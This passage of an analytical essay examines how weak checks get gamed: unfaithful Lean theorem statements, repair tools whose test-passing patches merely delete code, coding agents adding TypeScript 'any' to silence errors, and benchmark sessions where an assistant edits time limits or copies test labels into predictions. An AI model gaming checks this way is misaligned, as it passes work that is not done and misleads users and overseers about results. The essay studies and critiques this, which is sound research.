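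Other omissions make a problem easier without making it trivial. A miniF2F problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad has two parts: proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determining when equality holds. Several versions contain only the inequality. Harmonic's version includes both parts, but its statement gives the answer to the second, that equality holds exactly when the triangle is equilateral.

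### Effects on prover scores

Faulty statements can also lower scores by making problems impossible to solve. An early CombiBench problem was to prove that any 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints, but the statement did not require the points to be different. If all the points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that were unprovable because of certified faults and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the original statements. After the corrections, DeepSeek solved three and Kimina solved two.

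This test used problems chosen because they were broken, so its result is weak evidence about a whole benchmark. Certified faults affect at most 2.5% of FormalMath's problems. If a prover solved 15% of those problems after correction, as DeepSeek's small model did in this test, its FormalMath score would rise by less than half a percentage point.

Correcting statements can also lower scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues replaced weakened ProofNet statements with corrected ones, the provers they tested solved fewer problems, though the researchers give no figures for the drop. The effects of impossible and overly easy problems on a benchmark's score can partly cancel out, so a plausible score does not show that the statements are correct.

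These faults matter more as provers improve. Joseph Myers noted in Jiang's thread that false statements probably mattered little when a prover solved 49 of 657 problems. If 5% of a benchmark's statements were false, they would account for half the failures of a prover that solves 90% of it.

### Finding wrong statements automatically

The scanning programs cannot check whether a statement matches the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems, most of which had known faults, asking about six kinds of error in each. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of its reports were correct. Such a model can help choose which statements a person should read, but a developer who discarded everything it flagged would lose many good ones.

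### Open problems with the wrong statement

The same faults matter more in open problems, where an accepted proof may be announced as a discovery. Several examples come from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which volunteers have translated into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Boris Alexeev used ChatGPT to explain known solutions and Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, to formalize them. The two systems formalized solutions to about ten problems with little human help.

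Aristotle also worked on Problem 124 on its own, but it proved a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof was valid, but it was a mistake to treat it as a solution to the intended problem.

Problem 480 shows how small such a mistake can be. Given an infinite sequence of numbers x₁, x₂, … between 0 and 1, the question is whether infinitely many pairs m and n satisfy

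|x_(m+n) − x_m| ≤ 1/(√5·n)

The Lean version required m to be non-zero when it should have required n to be non-zero. If n is 0, the left side is x_m − x_m, which is 0. The right side is a division by zero, which Lean defines as 0. The inequality then holds for every m, so infinitely many pairs satisfy it and the statement is trivially true.

In a third case, Problem 56, the formal version lacked a hypothesis. Attempts to prove the statements exposed all these errors, so a prover can also be used to test statements. A surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement. But if a faulty statement is still difficult, its proof may be long and impressive, and nothing about it will look suspicious.

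The Xena post of November 2026 on AI-generated mathematics treats the correctness of the statement as a separate criterion from whether the code compiles. Roughly 325 of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Each has at least one Lean statement, and someone has to compare each statement with the claim in the paper.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows when acceptance by Lean is strong evidence. No person could check its 17 million lines by reading them. The statement they prove, which was already in Mathlib, amounts to this:

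```lean
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, with two exceptions. The first is −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function is known to be zero. The second is s = 1, where the function has no finite value but Lean assigns it one.

A reader can check these conditions for the kinds of error found in the benchmarks. Overly broad exceptions would weaken the theorem, but these exclude only the known zeros and one point where the original function is undefined. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so the condition uses `n + 1` to make the list of zeros begin at −2.

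The statement also depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is longer, but Mathlib includes proofs that help confirm the definition is right. One shows that the function equals the usual infinite series, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. Another shows that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the rest of the plane has both properties, so `riemannZeta` must be the function mathematicians mean.

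The effort needed to inspect a result therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines about a famous function, and experts have vetted that statement even though nobody has proved it. A benchmark may have thousands of statements that nobody has read as closely, and an AI-generated paper may introduce new definitions that nobody has tested in a library.

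The remaining risk is a soundness bug, an error in the checking software that lets the kernel accept a false theorem. Such a bug would be far more serious than the one in DeepSeek's case. Several independent checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a bug in one kernel would not be enough to explain the result, because every checker would have to accept the same false step.

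## Program repair and coding agents that satisfy a check by doing less

Researchers building automatic program-repair tools encountered the problem of weak checks years before language models could write useful code. A repair tool takes a program with a bug and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It generates many small changes, called patches, and accepts any patch that makes all the tests pass. The tests act as a filter, and no model learns from the results, so which patches get through depends only on the search and the tests.

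GenProg, a prominent program repair tool, builds patches by copying and deleting lines of the existing program. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Two related tools, RSRepair and AE, had similar success. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tests on the patches and compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones.

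| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported as fixed | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches that gave the right output on every test | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of these, patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A deletion here means removing a line or block, or inserting a `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it. The totals make the tools look slightly worse than they are, because 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did and needed no repair.

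### Tests that looked only at the exit code

Most of the patches that GenProg accepted as passing their tests actually failed them. The cause was the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends. By convention, 0 means success.

For libtiff, a library for TIFF images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the exit code was 0. A patch that made an image converter quit immediately with code 0 would pass such a script. Of the 155 accepted GenProg patches for libtiff, 137 produced wrong output on the tests' own inputs.

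The problem with the programming language PHP was stranger. Its test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran that script with the patched copy of PHP it was supposed to be testing, so a bad patch could change the verdict on itself. GenProg's software also threw away the part of the status code in which Unix records a crash. If a patch made the test script crash, the result looked the same as a pass. Of 196 accepted patches for PHP, 167 gave wrong output on at least one test. (The paper gives 138 in one passage, but only 167 fits its totals.)

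All 304 false passes were patches for PHP and libtiff. GenProg's other 63 accepted patches were for programs whose tests compared outputs. All 63 passed their tests, but only three were correct. Comparing outputs in every test would have removed the 304 false passes, but 105 of the 110 remaining patches would still have been wrong.

### Kali, a tool that only deletes

The remaining wrong patches passed because the tests covered too little. Often the only test that exercised a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so deleting the feature removed that failure without causing any others.

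Some of these deletions were dangerous. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow, and the generated patches removed the check. That reopened an old security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. Other patches left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that can only delete a statement or block, force an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or insert a `return`. It tries these changes on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the bug and accepts a patch if all the tests pass. There were fewer than 1,700 candidates for each of the bugs it patched.

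On the same 105 bugs, Kali found passing patches for 27 and correct ones for three. AE matched both totals, and GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two. The exit-code errors can't explain Kali's result, because Qi and colleagues had repaired the test software before running Kali. Kali's three correct patches were for bugs that needed only a removal or a forced condition. In two of those cases, the developers' own fix also only deleted an `if` statement.

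If a tool that only removes code scores as well as tools that can add it, the score is weak evidence of the ability to repair programs. As an easy precaution, anyone designing a reward could measure how well a policy of deleting things does on a check before training on it. AlphaVerus does something similar for specifications by requesting the simplest program that meets each one.

Of the 24 bugs for which Kali found only wrong patches, 13 had a patch on the same line of code that the developers later changed. A deletion that makes a test pass is therefore decent evidence of where the bug is, but it shouldn't be mistaken for the fix.

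### Stricter tests and better candidates

Better tests blocked GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues fixed the test software, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none.

They give two possible reasons. GenProg may rarely have been able to construct a correct patch from existing lines of code. A later tool with a larger set of possible changes could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have constructed only three of those patches. The search also had little guidance, because GenProg ranked candidates by the number of tests passed and most bugs had only one failing test. A candidate either fixed that test or scored no better than the original program.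 This leaves the search close to random, a problem that staged rewards are meant to solve.

Prophet, a tool by two of the same researchers, found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs. It did better by changing which patches it tried first, based on what it had learned from past human fixes about how successful patches tend to look. In the formula for filtering, p(x) = a(x)b(x)/Z, Prophet improved a(x), the probability of each candidate before the check, and left b(x) unchanged.

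A language model trained on human code is also more likely from the start to produce changes that people would make, so I would not expect it to rely almost entirely on deletion the way GenProg did.

 But human code also contains shortcuts, and a model can learn those too.

### Agents that turn off the type checker

TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, has a well-known shortcut of this kind. Suppose an order has a field named `total`, and a function misspells it:

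```ts
function withTax(order: Order): number {
  return order.totl * 1.2;
}
```

The compiler reports that `totl` doesn't exist. The fix is to correct the spelling, but a programmer can take a shortcut and write `(order as any).totl`, which turns off type checking for that value. The program then compiles and runs without crashing, but the function returns `NaN`, JavaScript's marker for an invalid number. If the programmer also adds a fallback, `((order as any).totl || 0)`, the function returns 0, which looks like a real result.

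Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, measured how often coding agents use TypeScript's `any` type. They searched a large public dataset of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, and selected those that changed types in TypeScript code. Agents wrote 545 of these and people wrote 269. The agents were Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex.

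Agents added `any`, which overrides the type checker, an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. The agents' pull requests also contained more of the other overrides, such as asserting that a value can't be null.

These averages come from very uneven data. The groups differed by only 0.32 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about six additions per pull request, so a minority of pull requests probably contained most of the `any` types. The agents' changes also used more than twice as many kinds of advanced type feature, including good ones, so they may simply have been larger or involved more work on types.

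The study also counts uses of `any` without checking whether they silenced errors. Some may be in new code that had never produced an error, and a few may be reasonable, since some values have no type that a programmer can know in advance. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that agents put compiling ahead of sound types is plausible, but showing it would require looking at what the compiler reported before each `any` appeared.

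Cursor added about 2.5 `any` types for each one it removed, and Codex added about 2.3, but Copilot removed more than it added. These differences may partly reflect differences in the agents' tasks.

### Whether maintainers accept the result

Lee and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of people's. Read alone, this suggests that reviewers preferred the agents' code, `any` types included. The rejection rates point the other way:

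| Outcome | Agents (545) | People (269) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 52% | 91% |

Nearly three quarters of the human pull requests had no decision, and maintainers rejected only seven. Among pull requests with a decision, people did much better than agents. The last row is not a fair comparison either, because the undecided pull requests may differ from the rest, but the data don't support the claim that maintainers favour agents' changes.

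*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which covered pull requests more generally, found a smaller gap in the same direction. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Acceptance also depends heavily on the kind of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that maintainers accepted 84.0% of agents' pull requests for routine chores and 55.4% of those for performance improvements, so a comparison can favor either side depending on which tasks each is given.

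Acceptance is a poor measure of correctness, because a reviewer can merge a wrong fix that compiles, and a correct fix can be rejected for unrelated reasons. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes by hand and found that the most common reasons for rejection concerned relevance. In 17.3% of cases the pull request had been inactive for a long time, and in 5.9% another change had replaced it.

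### Why the cause is hard to establish

A reward for compiling would encourage a model to write `any`, just as such rewards encouraged shorter functions in the experiments. But a model could also write `any` for other reasons. It can learn to do so from ordinary training data, since people use `any` too. Training on users' approval could reinforce the habit if users approve once the error messages disappear. Or the user may have asked only for a build that succeeds.

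Selection can also happen while the agent works, if it reruns the compiler after every edit and stops when the errors are gone. GPT-5.2's repairs to Lean statements showed that such a loop can let through many more unfaithful results without any further training.

Developers rarely publish their filters and rewards, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart by counting `any` types in finished code. The cause was much clearer with GenProg because it had no training data and no users to please, and Qi and colleagues could inspect both the search and the tests. In a comparable experiment on agents, researchers would give a model the same type errors and instructions before and after training on a compile reward, then count how many errors it fixed and how many it silenced.

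### Failures that produce no error

Searching for `any` at least finds the places where someone turned off the type checker. Code that runs but returns invented results is harder to find because it can look like ordinary code.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests whether language models can detect code that satisfies a check without doing the task. Its benchmark has 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which contain such code. In one, the assistant changes a time limit instead of making the code faster. In another, it copies the correct labels of a test set into a model's predictions, so the program runs but reports a score that doesn't measure the model's performance.

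GPT-5.2 did best, with an F1 detection score of 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it saw each one alone. F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms, so 63% isn't the share of cases the model found. All the models tested had more trouble detecting shortcuts that depended on the meaning of the code than those visible in its syntax.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the benchmark's sessions, and software engineers reviewed them. The sessions are therefore evidence of how well the models of January 2026 detect this behavior, but not of how often agents behave this way in real projects.

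### A reward for creating a file

Developers can catch some of these shortcuts before training. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces training tasks for computer-use agents, which read screenshots and send clicks and keystrokes to operate software. Each task needs a small program that inspects the computer after the agent finishes and gives a reward from 0 to 1.

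If the task is to export a report as a PDF, a careless reward program might give credit whenever a file with the right name exists. An agent could then earn that credit by creating an empty file. CUA-GYM bans such rewards, as well as those that always return success or that replace a check with a comment such as "assume X is correct". Software scans every draft reward program for these patterns and sends back any that contain one for revision before an agent trains on it.

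The scan is necessary because the system's other automatic tests would miss the problem. One language model sets up the computer as it should look before and after the task. Another writes the reward program without seeing how the first set up those states. The reward program must give 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one. A program that only checks whether the file exists passes both tests, since the file is missing at the start and present at the end. Only a third state, with an empty file, would expose the fault.

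A scan for known patterns can miss checks that are too loose. A reward program that requires a file to be larger than zero bytes does inspect a property of the file, but a file containing one letter would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overly loose checks may remain. They use two further filters, a vote by several language models and a trial in which a strong agent attempts each task. A separate model judges the final screenshot from the trial, and if it disagrees strongly with the reward program, the task goes back for revision. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial another 1,278, for faults of many kinds, leaving 32,112.

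Training on a sample of these tasks raised the smaller of two models from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a separate test of computer use, and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. Both also improved on websites they had not seen in training. The rewards must therefore have tracked real success fairly well, even though the runs used no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues did not train a model with the banned rewards, so the results don't show how much harm the scan prevented.

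The trained models learned to combine several actions in a single turn, such as typing text and pressing a key, and finished tasks in 33–45% fewer steps with the same success rate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limit on steps, because attempts that ran out of time earned less. The shortcut was harmless here because the reward still required the finished work. It could be harmful in other cases, because the reward programs check only the final state and can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of steps that produces the same result.

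## Validity filters for molecules and software test inputs

Chemists who design molecules by computer and engineers who test software also check whether generated outputs are valid. Some discard invalid outputs, some use notations that can't express them, and some reward a generator for each valid output. These three approaches have had very different effects.

### Molecules written as text

SMILES, a notation from 1988, represents a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol is `CCO`, two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left out. Parentheses mark branches, and a pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring, so cyclohexane is `C1CCCCC1`. *Representation of Molecules by Sequences of Instructions* explains that one unmatched parenthesis or digit makes the whole string invalid.

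Researchers usually check validity with RDKit, a chemistry software library. *UnCorrupt SMILES* sorts the strings that RDKit rejects into six groups: general syntax errors, unclosed rings, unmatched parentheses, duplicate bonds, impossible aromatic systems and atoms with too many bonds. The check therefore covers some chemistry as well as syntax. For example, the string `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C` is grammatical, but RDKit rejects it because its first carbon has five bonds and carbon can form only four.

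A valid string may still describe a molecule that is unstable, impossible to make or useless as a drug. The single letter `C`, which stands for methane, always passes RDKit's check. RDKit can also reject a string because of a small error in how it writes a sensible molecule. Blopig's *Out of the box RDKit-valid is an imperfect metric* suggests that many rejections may come from the way models write certain ring nitrogens, rather than from carbons with five bonds.

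### A generator that adds one carbon atom

*GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) introduced a standard set of benchmarks for molecule generators. Besides validity, it measures uniqueness (the share of valid molecules that are distinct) and novelty (the share of those that are absent from the training set).

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues showed in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019) that these scores can mean little. Their AddCarbon model takes a molecule from the training set and inserts the letter `C` at a random place in its SMILES string. The model returns the new string if it is valid and its molecule is not already in the training set. Ethanol, `CCO`, might become propanol, `CCCO`.

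The table gives some of the scores, as listed in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper. The last row is based on the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which uses a neural network to compare generated molecules with known ones. GuacaMol converts this distance to a score on which 1 is the closest match.

| Score | Copying training molecules | AddCarbon | LSTM (a neural network that writes SMILES) | GraphMCTS (a search over molecular structures) |
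|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 1.000 |
| Uniqueness | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Novelty | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.994 |
| Similarity to known molecules | 0.929 | 0.871 | 0.913 | 0.015 |

AddCarbon beat every trained model except the LSTM on similarity, although it had learned nothing about chemistry. The novelty score counts only exact matches as copies, so adding one atom to a known molecule is enough to make it count as new. GraphMCTS had almost the same validity, uniqueness and novelty scores, but its molecules looked almost nothing like known ones. These three scores therefore can't be used to tell near-copies from molecules that barely resemble known ones.

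AddCarbon's validity score is perfect partly because it discards invalid molecules before validity is measured. The LSTM would also score 1.000 if its developers filtered its output in the same way.

*Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation* (2019) similarly found that validity, uniqueness and novelty did not clearly separate trained models from a generator that made random choices.

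*ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build biological AI tools, still uses validity as the primary score for one molecule-design task. The score has to exclude empty molecules because RDKit accepts an empty string, and it does. *ReproBAIT* also reports uniqueness, novelty and the ChemNet distance, and warns that uniqueness and novelty don't demonstrate useful biological activity. AddCarbon's molecules would still count as novel under its definition.

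### Discarding invalid strings or repairing them

SELFIES, a notation published in 2020, makes invalid molecules impossible to write. Its decoder tracks how many bonds each atom can still form and changes or ignores any symbol that would exceed the limit. For example, `[F][=C]` specifies a double bond between fluorine and carbon. Fluorine can form only one bond, so the decoder uses a single bond instead.

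Skinnider (2024), in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, trained 90 models on SMILES and 90 on SELFIES, varying the size and diversity of the training data. In the main comparison, the models were trained on random sets of 100,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of molecules with known biological activity, and each generated 500,000 strings. On average, 90.2% of the SMILES strings were valid, compared with 100% of the SELFIES strings. But after the invalid strings were removed, the SMILES models' new molecules matched the training set better than the SELFIES models' did. This advantage was larger when the SMILES models had generated more invalid strings.

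The models assigned invalid SMILES lower probability than valid ones, partly because the invalid strings were longer. But the difference remained when Skinnider compared the average probability per token. An invalid string was therefore a sign that the model had learned that kind of string poorly, and discarding it removed a low-quality sample.

To test whether discarding invalid outputs caused the improvement, Skinnider took SELFIES strings that the models had already generated and changed only the decoder. Allowing carbon to form five bonds let some strings decode to invalid molecules, which RDKit then removed. The remaining molecules matched the training set better than before, and removing all the bond limits improved the match further. This is strong evidence that discarding caused the improvement, because the trained models stayed the same.

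Discarding broken strings leaves the relative probabilities of valid outputs unchanged, but repair adds each broken string's probability to that of the molecule the decoder turns it into. Suppose 10% of strings are broken, and repair turns half of those into molecules with an odd type of ring that appears in only 1% of valid strings. Discarding the broken strings keeps the ring's share at 1%, while repairing them raises it to 90% × 1% + 10% × 50% = 5.9%.

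Skinnider found that the largest bias was in the rings. SELFIES models generated too few aromatic rings, such as benzene, and too many non-aromatic ones. Turning off the bond limits reversed this difference.

The bias also affected how well the models explored new molecules. Skinnider trained models on 100,000 molecules from GDB-13, a list of about 975 million possible small molecules, and sampled 100 million strings from each. The SMILES models produced fewer valid molecules but reproduced more of the list, because many of the SELFIES molecules fell outside it.

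SMILES has biases of its own. *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* found that SMILES models have trouble with molecules with many rings, partly because these need longer strings. A filter would worsen this by removing a larger share of the long strings. Even without the bond limits, SELFIES models generally did worse than SMILES models, so repair can't explain the whole gap.

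### Later evidence on guaranteed validity

Several later papers also found that SELFIES produces less realistic molecules, though they explain it differently. *PROFIS*, a system for designing drug-like molecules, produced strained rings, long carbon chains and badly assembled aromatic systems when it used SELFIES. The paper attributes this partly to SELFIES writing aromatic rings as alternating single and double bonds. *Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design* points out that the same SELFIES symbol can mean different things in different places, which makes the notation harder to learn. Both explanations could account for some of the gap that remained in Skinnider's experiment.

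Tao, Tang and colleagues, in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025), found that general-purpose language models given a few examples also did worse with SELFIES. They had the model write SMILES and used SELFIES only to repair invalid strings, and they report 100% validity with no loss on their other measures. This is compatible with Skinnider's result, because a user who asks for one particular molecule may prefer an approximate answer to none, while a chemist sampling a large library can draw again.

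Higher validity can improve overall results even when the valid answers are no closer to the reference. *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* compared the two notations on predicting a fragment of a molecule, a task with one reference answer. DeepSMILES, a variant of SMILES with simpler rules for rings and branches, raised validity from 43.5% to 54.2%. Among valid answers, similarity to the reference was nearly the same, at 0.67 for SMILES and 0.66 for DeepSMILES. DeepSMILES does clearly better if invalid answers count as zero, averaging about 0.36 compared with 0.29 for SMILES.

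Scores that cover only valid outputs can penalize the better model. In *Chemical Language Model Linker*, one model produced valid molecules 11 percentage points more often than another, but its valid molecules were less similar to the references on average. The paper suggests that the additional molecules were harder ones that the other model had failed to write.

*Representing Molecules with Algebraic Data Types* (2025) favours building validity in, because a program that samples random characters spends most of its computing time on strings that aren't molecules. This is a good argument for a generator that hasn't learned the notation, but a much weaker one for Skinnider's models, because only about one in ten of their strings was invalid. Checking is also fast: RDKit took 7.5 minutes on one processor to check a million strings.

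### Optimizing molecules for a score

Reinforcement learning has produced trivial molecules even when the reward covered more than validity. Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier work that rewarded drug-likeness and a measure of fat solubility. Despite handwritten penalties for undesirable strings, the model could exploit the reward by writing unrealistically simple molecules.

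Their own method trains the model towards a target based on the original model:

log P_target(x) = log P_original(x) + σS(x)

Here S(x) is the score of molecule x, and σ sets how much the score matters. Apart from a normalizing constant, this is the same target a KL penalty gives, with σ in place of 1/β.

Renz and colleagues also tested three optimizers on predicted activity against three drug targets. Each optimizer searched for molecules that scored highly on one classifier, and a second classifier, trained on different data, served as a control. The first classifier's score kept rising, but the control score lagged behind and sometimes fell. Many of the high-scoring molecules were valid but contained reactive groups or structures that chemists could not make.

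### Why a fuzzer needs valid inputs

A fuzzer tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Most programs parse their input first and reject anything malformed. If a fuzzer gives a compiler only programs with syntax errors, it tests the parser but never reaches the code that optimizes programs.

Generating random inputs and discarding the invalid ones often fails. *Quickly Generating Diverse Valid Test Inputs with Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Lemieux and colleagues, 2020) shows this with binary search trees, which are branching data structures with smaller values to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. Among 1,000 randomly generated trees, only 20 were valid search trees with at least three nodes, and only one of those had five nodes. The filter mostly kept tiny trees, which test very little.

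The same kind of filter worked well on SMILES because the model had already been trained on real molecules. A random tree generator has had no training on search trees, so it produces valid ones only by chance, and small trees are the most likely to be valid.

### Rewarding validity alone

Reddy and colleagues point out that a generator could achieve perfect validity by making the same choices every time. They did not test this, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) did in *ALPHAPROG*. They trained a neural network from scratch to test a compiler by writing programs in BF, a programming language with eight one-character instructions. The network received a reward of +1 if a finished program compiled and −1 if it didn't.

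By the 20,000th program, every output was valid, but the network had learned only an easy pattern, such as `,,,,,,,,`, which reads input eight times, or `>>>>>>>>`, which moves a memory pointer eight places.

This resembles the repeated Python function in Korbak and colleagues' experiment, but AlphaProg had no base model to keep its output close to human code. Its learning method was also designed to find the single best next character, which favours repetition. Training phased out random choices over the same period, so some of the rise in validity would have happened anyway.

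This reward is easy to compare with a filter in BF, because the language's only syntax rule is that square brackets must match. Of the 16.8 million possible strings of eight instructions, about 3.2 million, or 19%, follow that rule. If a developer sampled from all the possible strings at random and discarded the invalid ones, each of the 3.2 million valid strings would be equally likely. Training with the validity reward achieved a higher pass rate by narrowing the output to a small fraction of those valid strings.

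### Adding a reward for novelty

Li and colleagues also tried a reward that added credit for reaching new parts of the compiler's code. The share of valid programs then fluctuated and approached 90% instead of 100%. Rewarding only reaching new code gave the lowest share of valid programs for most of the run. Trying unfamiliar combinations produces more errors, so greater variety comes with some loss of validity.

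Reddy and colleagues' system, RLCheck, rewards novelty directly. The reward is 20 for a valid input it has not produced before, 0 for a repeated valid input, and -1 for an invalid one. It makes a quarter of its choices at random. On search trees, the best version produced about ten times as many distinct valid trees as random generation. It moved on to larger trees as it used up the small ones, because the reward for repeating a small tree was 0.

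Three versions of RLCheck used different amounts of information about earlier choices when making each new choice. In a comparison, the version that generated the most distinct valid trees generated the fewest valid trees overall, so a developer who selected for total valid outputs would have rejected the version with the most variety.

They then tested RLCheck on four real Java programs, with five minutes for each run. It produced 1.4 to 40 times as many diverse valid inputs as existing tools, where "diverse" means the inputs made the program execute differently. But the amount of code these inputs reached soon levelled off, and no tool was best on all four programs. Reddy and colleagues suspect that RLCheck was producing many variations on its first successes.

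RLCheck also found fewer bugs in total. QuickCheck, which generates inputs at random, found all six bugs that turned up in the experiment. Zest, which uses information about the code each input reaches, found five, and RLCheck found four. RLCheck did better than QuickCheck on Apache Ant, a program with very strict input rules. It found the one known bug there in half of its runs, while QuickCheck found it in a tenth. Four of the six bugs were in Rhino, which accepted over 30% of random inputs, so a plain generator with a filter was enough there.

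The reward can also fail to guide learning when the validity rules are strict. In some runs on Ant, RLCheck found no valid input in five minutes, so it had no success to learn from. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group fails.

A novelty reward therefore prevents exact repetition, but any further benefit depends on what counts as new. RLCheck received the full reward for any input it had not produced before, just as AddCarbon's molecules counted as novel because of one extra atom. Rewarding inputs that reach different code is stricter, but when Reddy and colleagues tried it, monitoring the code slowed RLCheck so much that it did worse on all four programs.

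### Where the check is applied

These results depend on the source of the candidates as well as on the role of the check:

| Experiment | Role of the validity check | Source of candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES models (2024) | Filter after sampling | Model trained on real molecules | Closer match to known molecules |
| Random search trees (2020) | Filter after sampling | Random choices | Mostly tiny trees |
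| AddCarbon (2019) | Filter after sampling, plus a novelty check | Slightly altered known molecules | Near-copies |
| SELFIES models (2024) | Built into the notation | Model trained on real molecules | Too many non-aromatic rings |
| AlphaProg, validity only (2022) | Reward | Network trained from scratch | One character repeated |
| RLCheck (2020) | Reward, plus a novelty reward | Learned choices | Many distinct inputs, but coverage levelled off |

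The filter did not make AddCarbon's molecules trivial, since they were near-copies before any check. With AlphaProg, the reward itself created the repetition.

Some newer fuzzers enforce validity with fixed rules and use learning only for variety. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025) extracts a grammar from a language's specification and makes a language model follow it. In *HiFuzz* (2026), which tests processors, a rule-based generator writes the instructions and learning agents choose the mix. The agents earn rewards for novelty and for reaching new parts of the design, so repeating an easy valid program earns no reward. The bias that SELFIES introduced matters less here, because a fuzzer's inputs don't need to resemble what people write.

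A fuzzer can also do well with many invalid inputs. *Fuzz4All* (2023), which uses language models to write test programs, reached 36.8% more code on average than the tools it was compared with, although its validity rate was 56.0% lower on average. Almost valid programs can expose bugs in the code that decides what to reject, and a fuzzer restricted to valid programs would never find those bugs.
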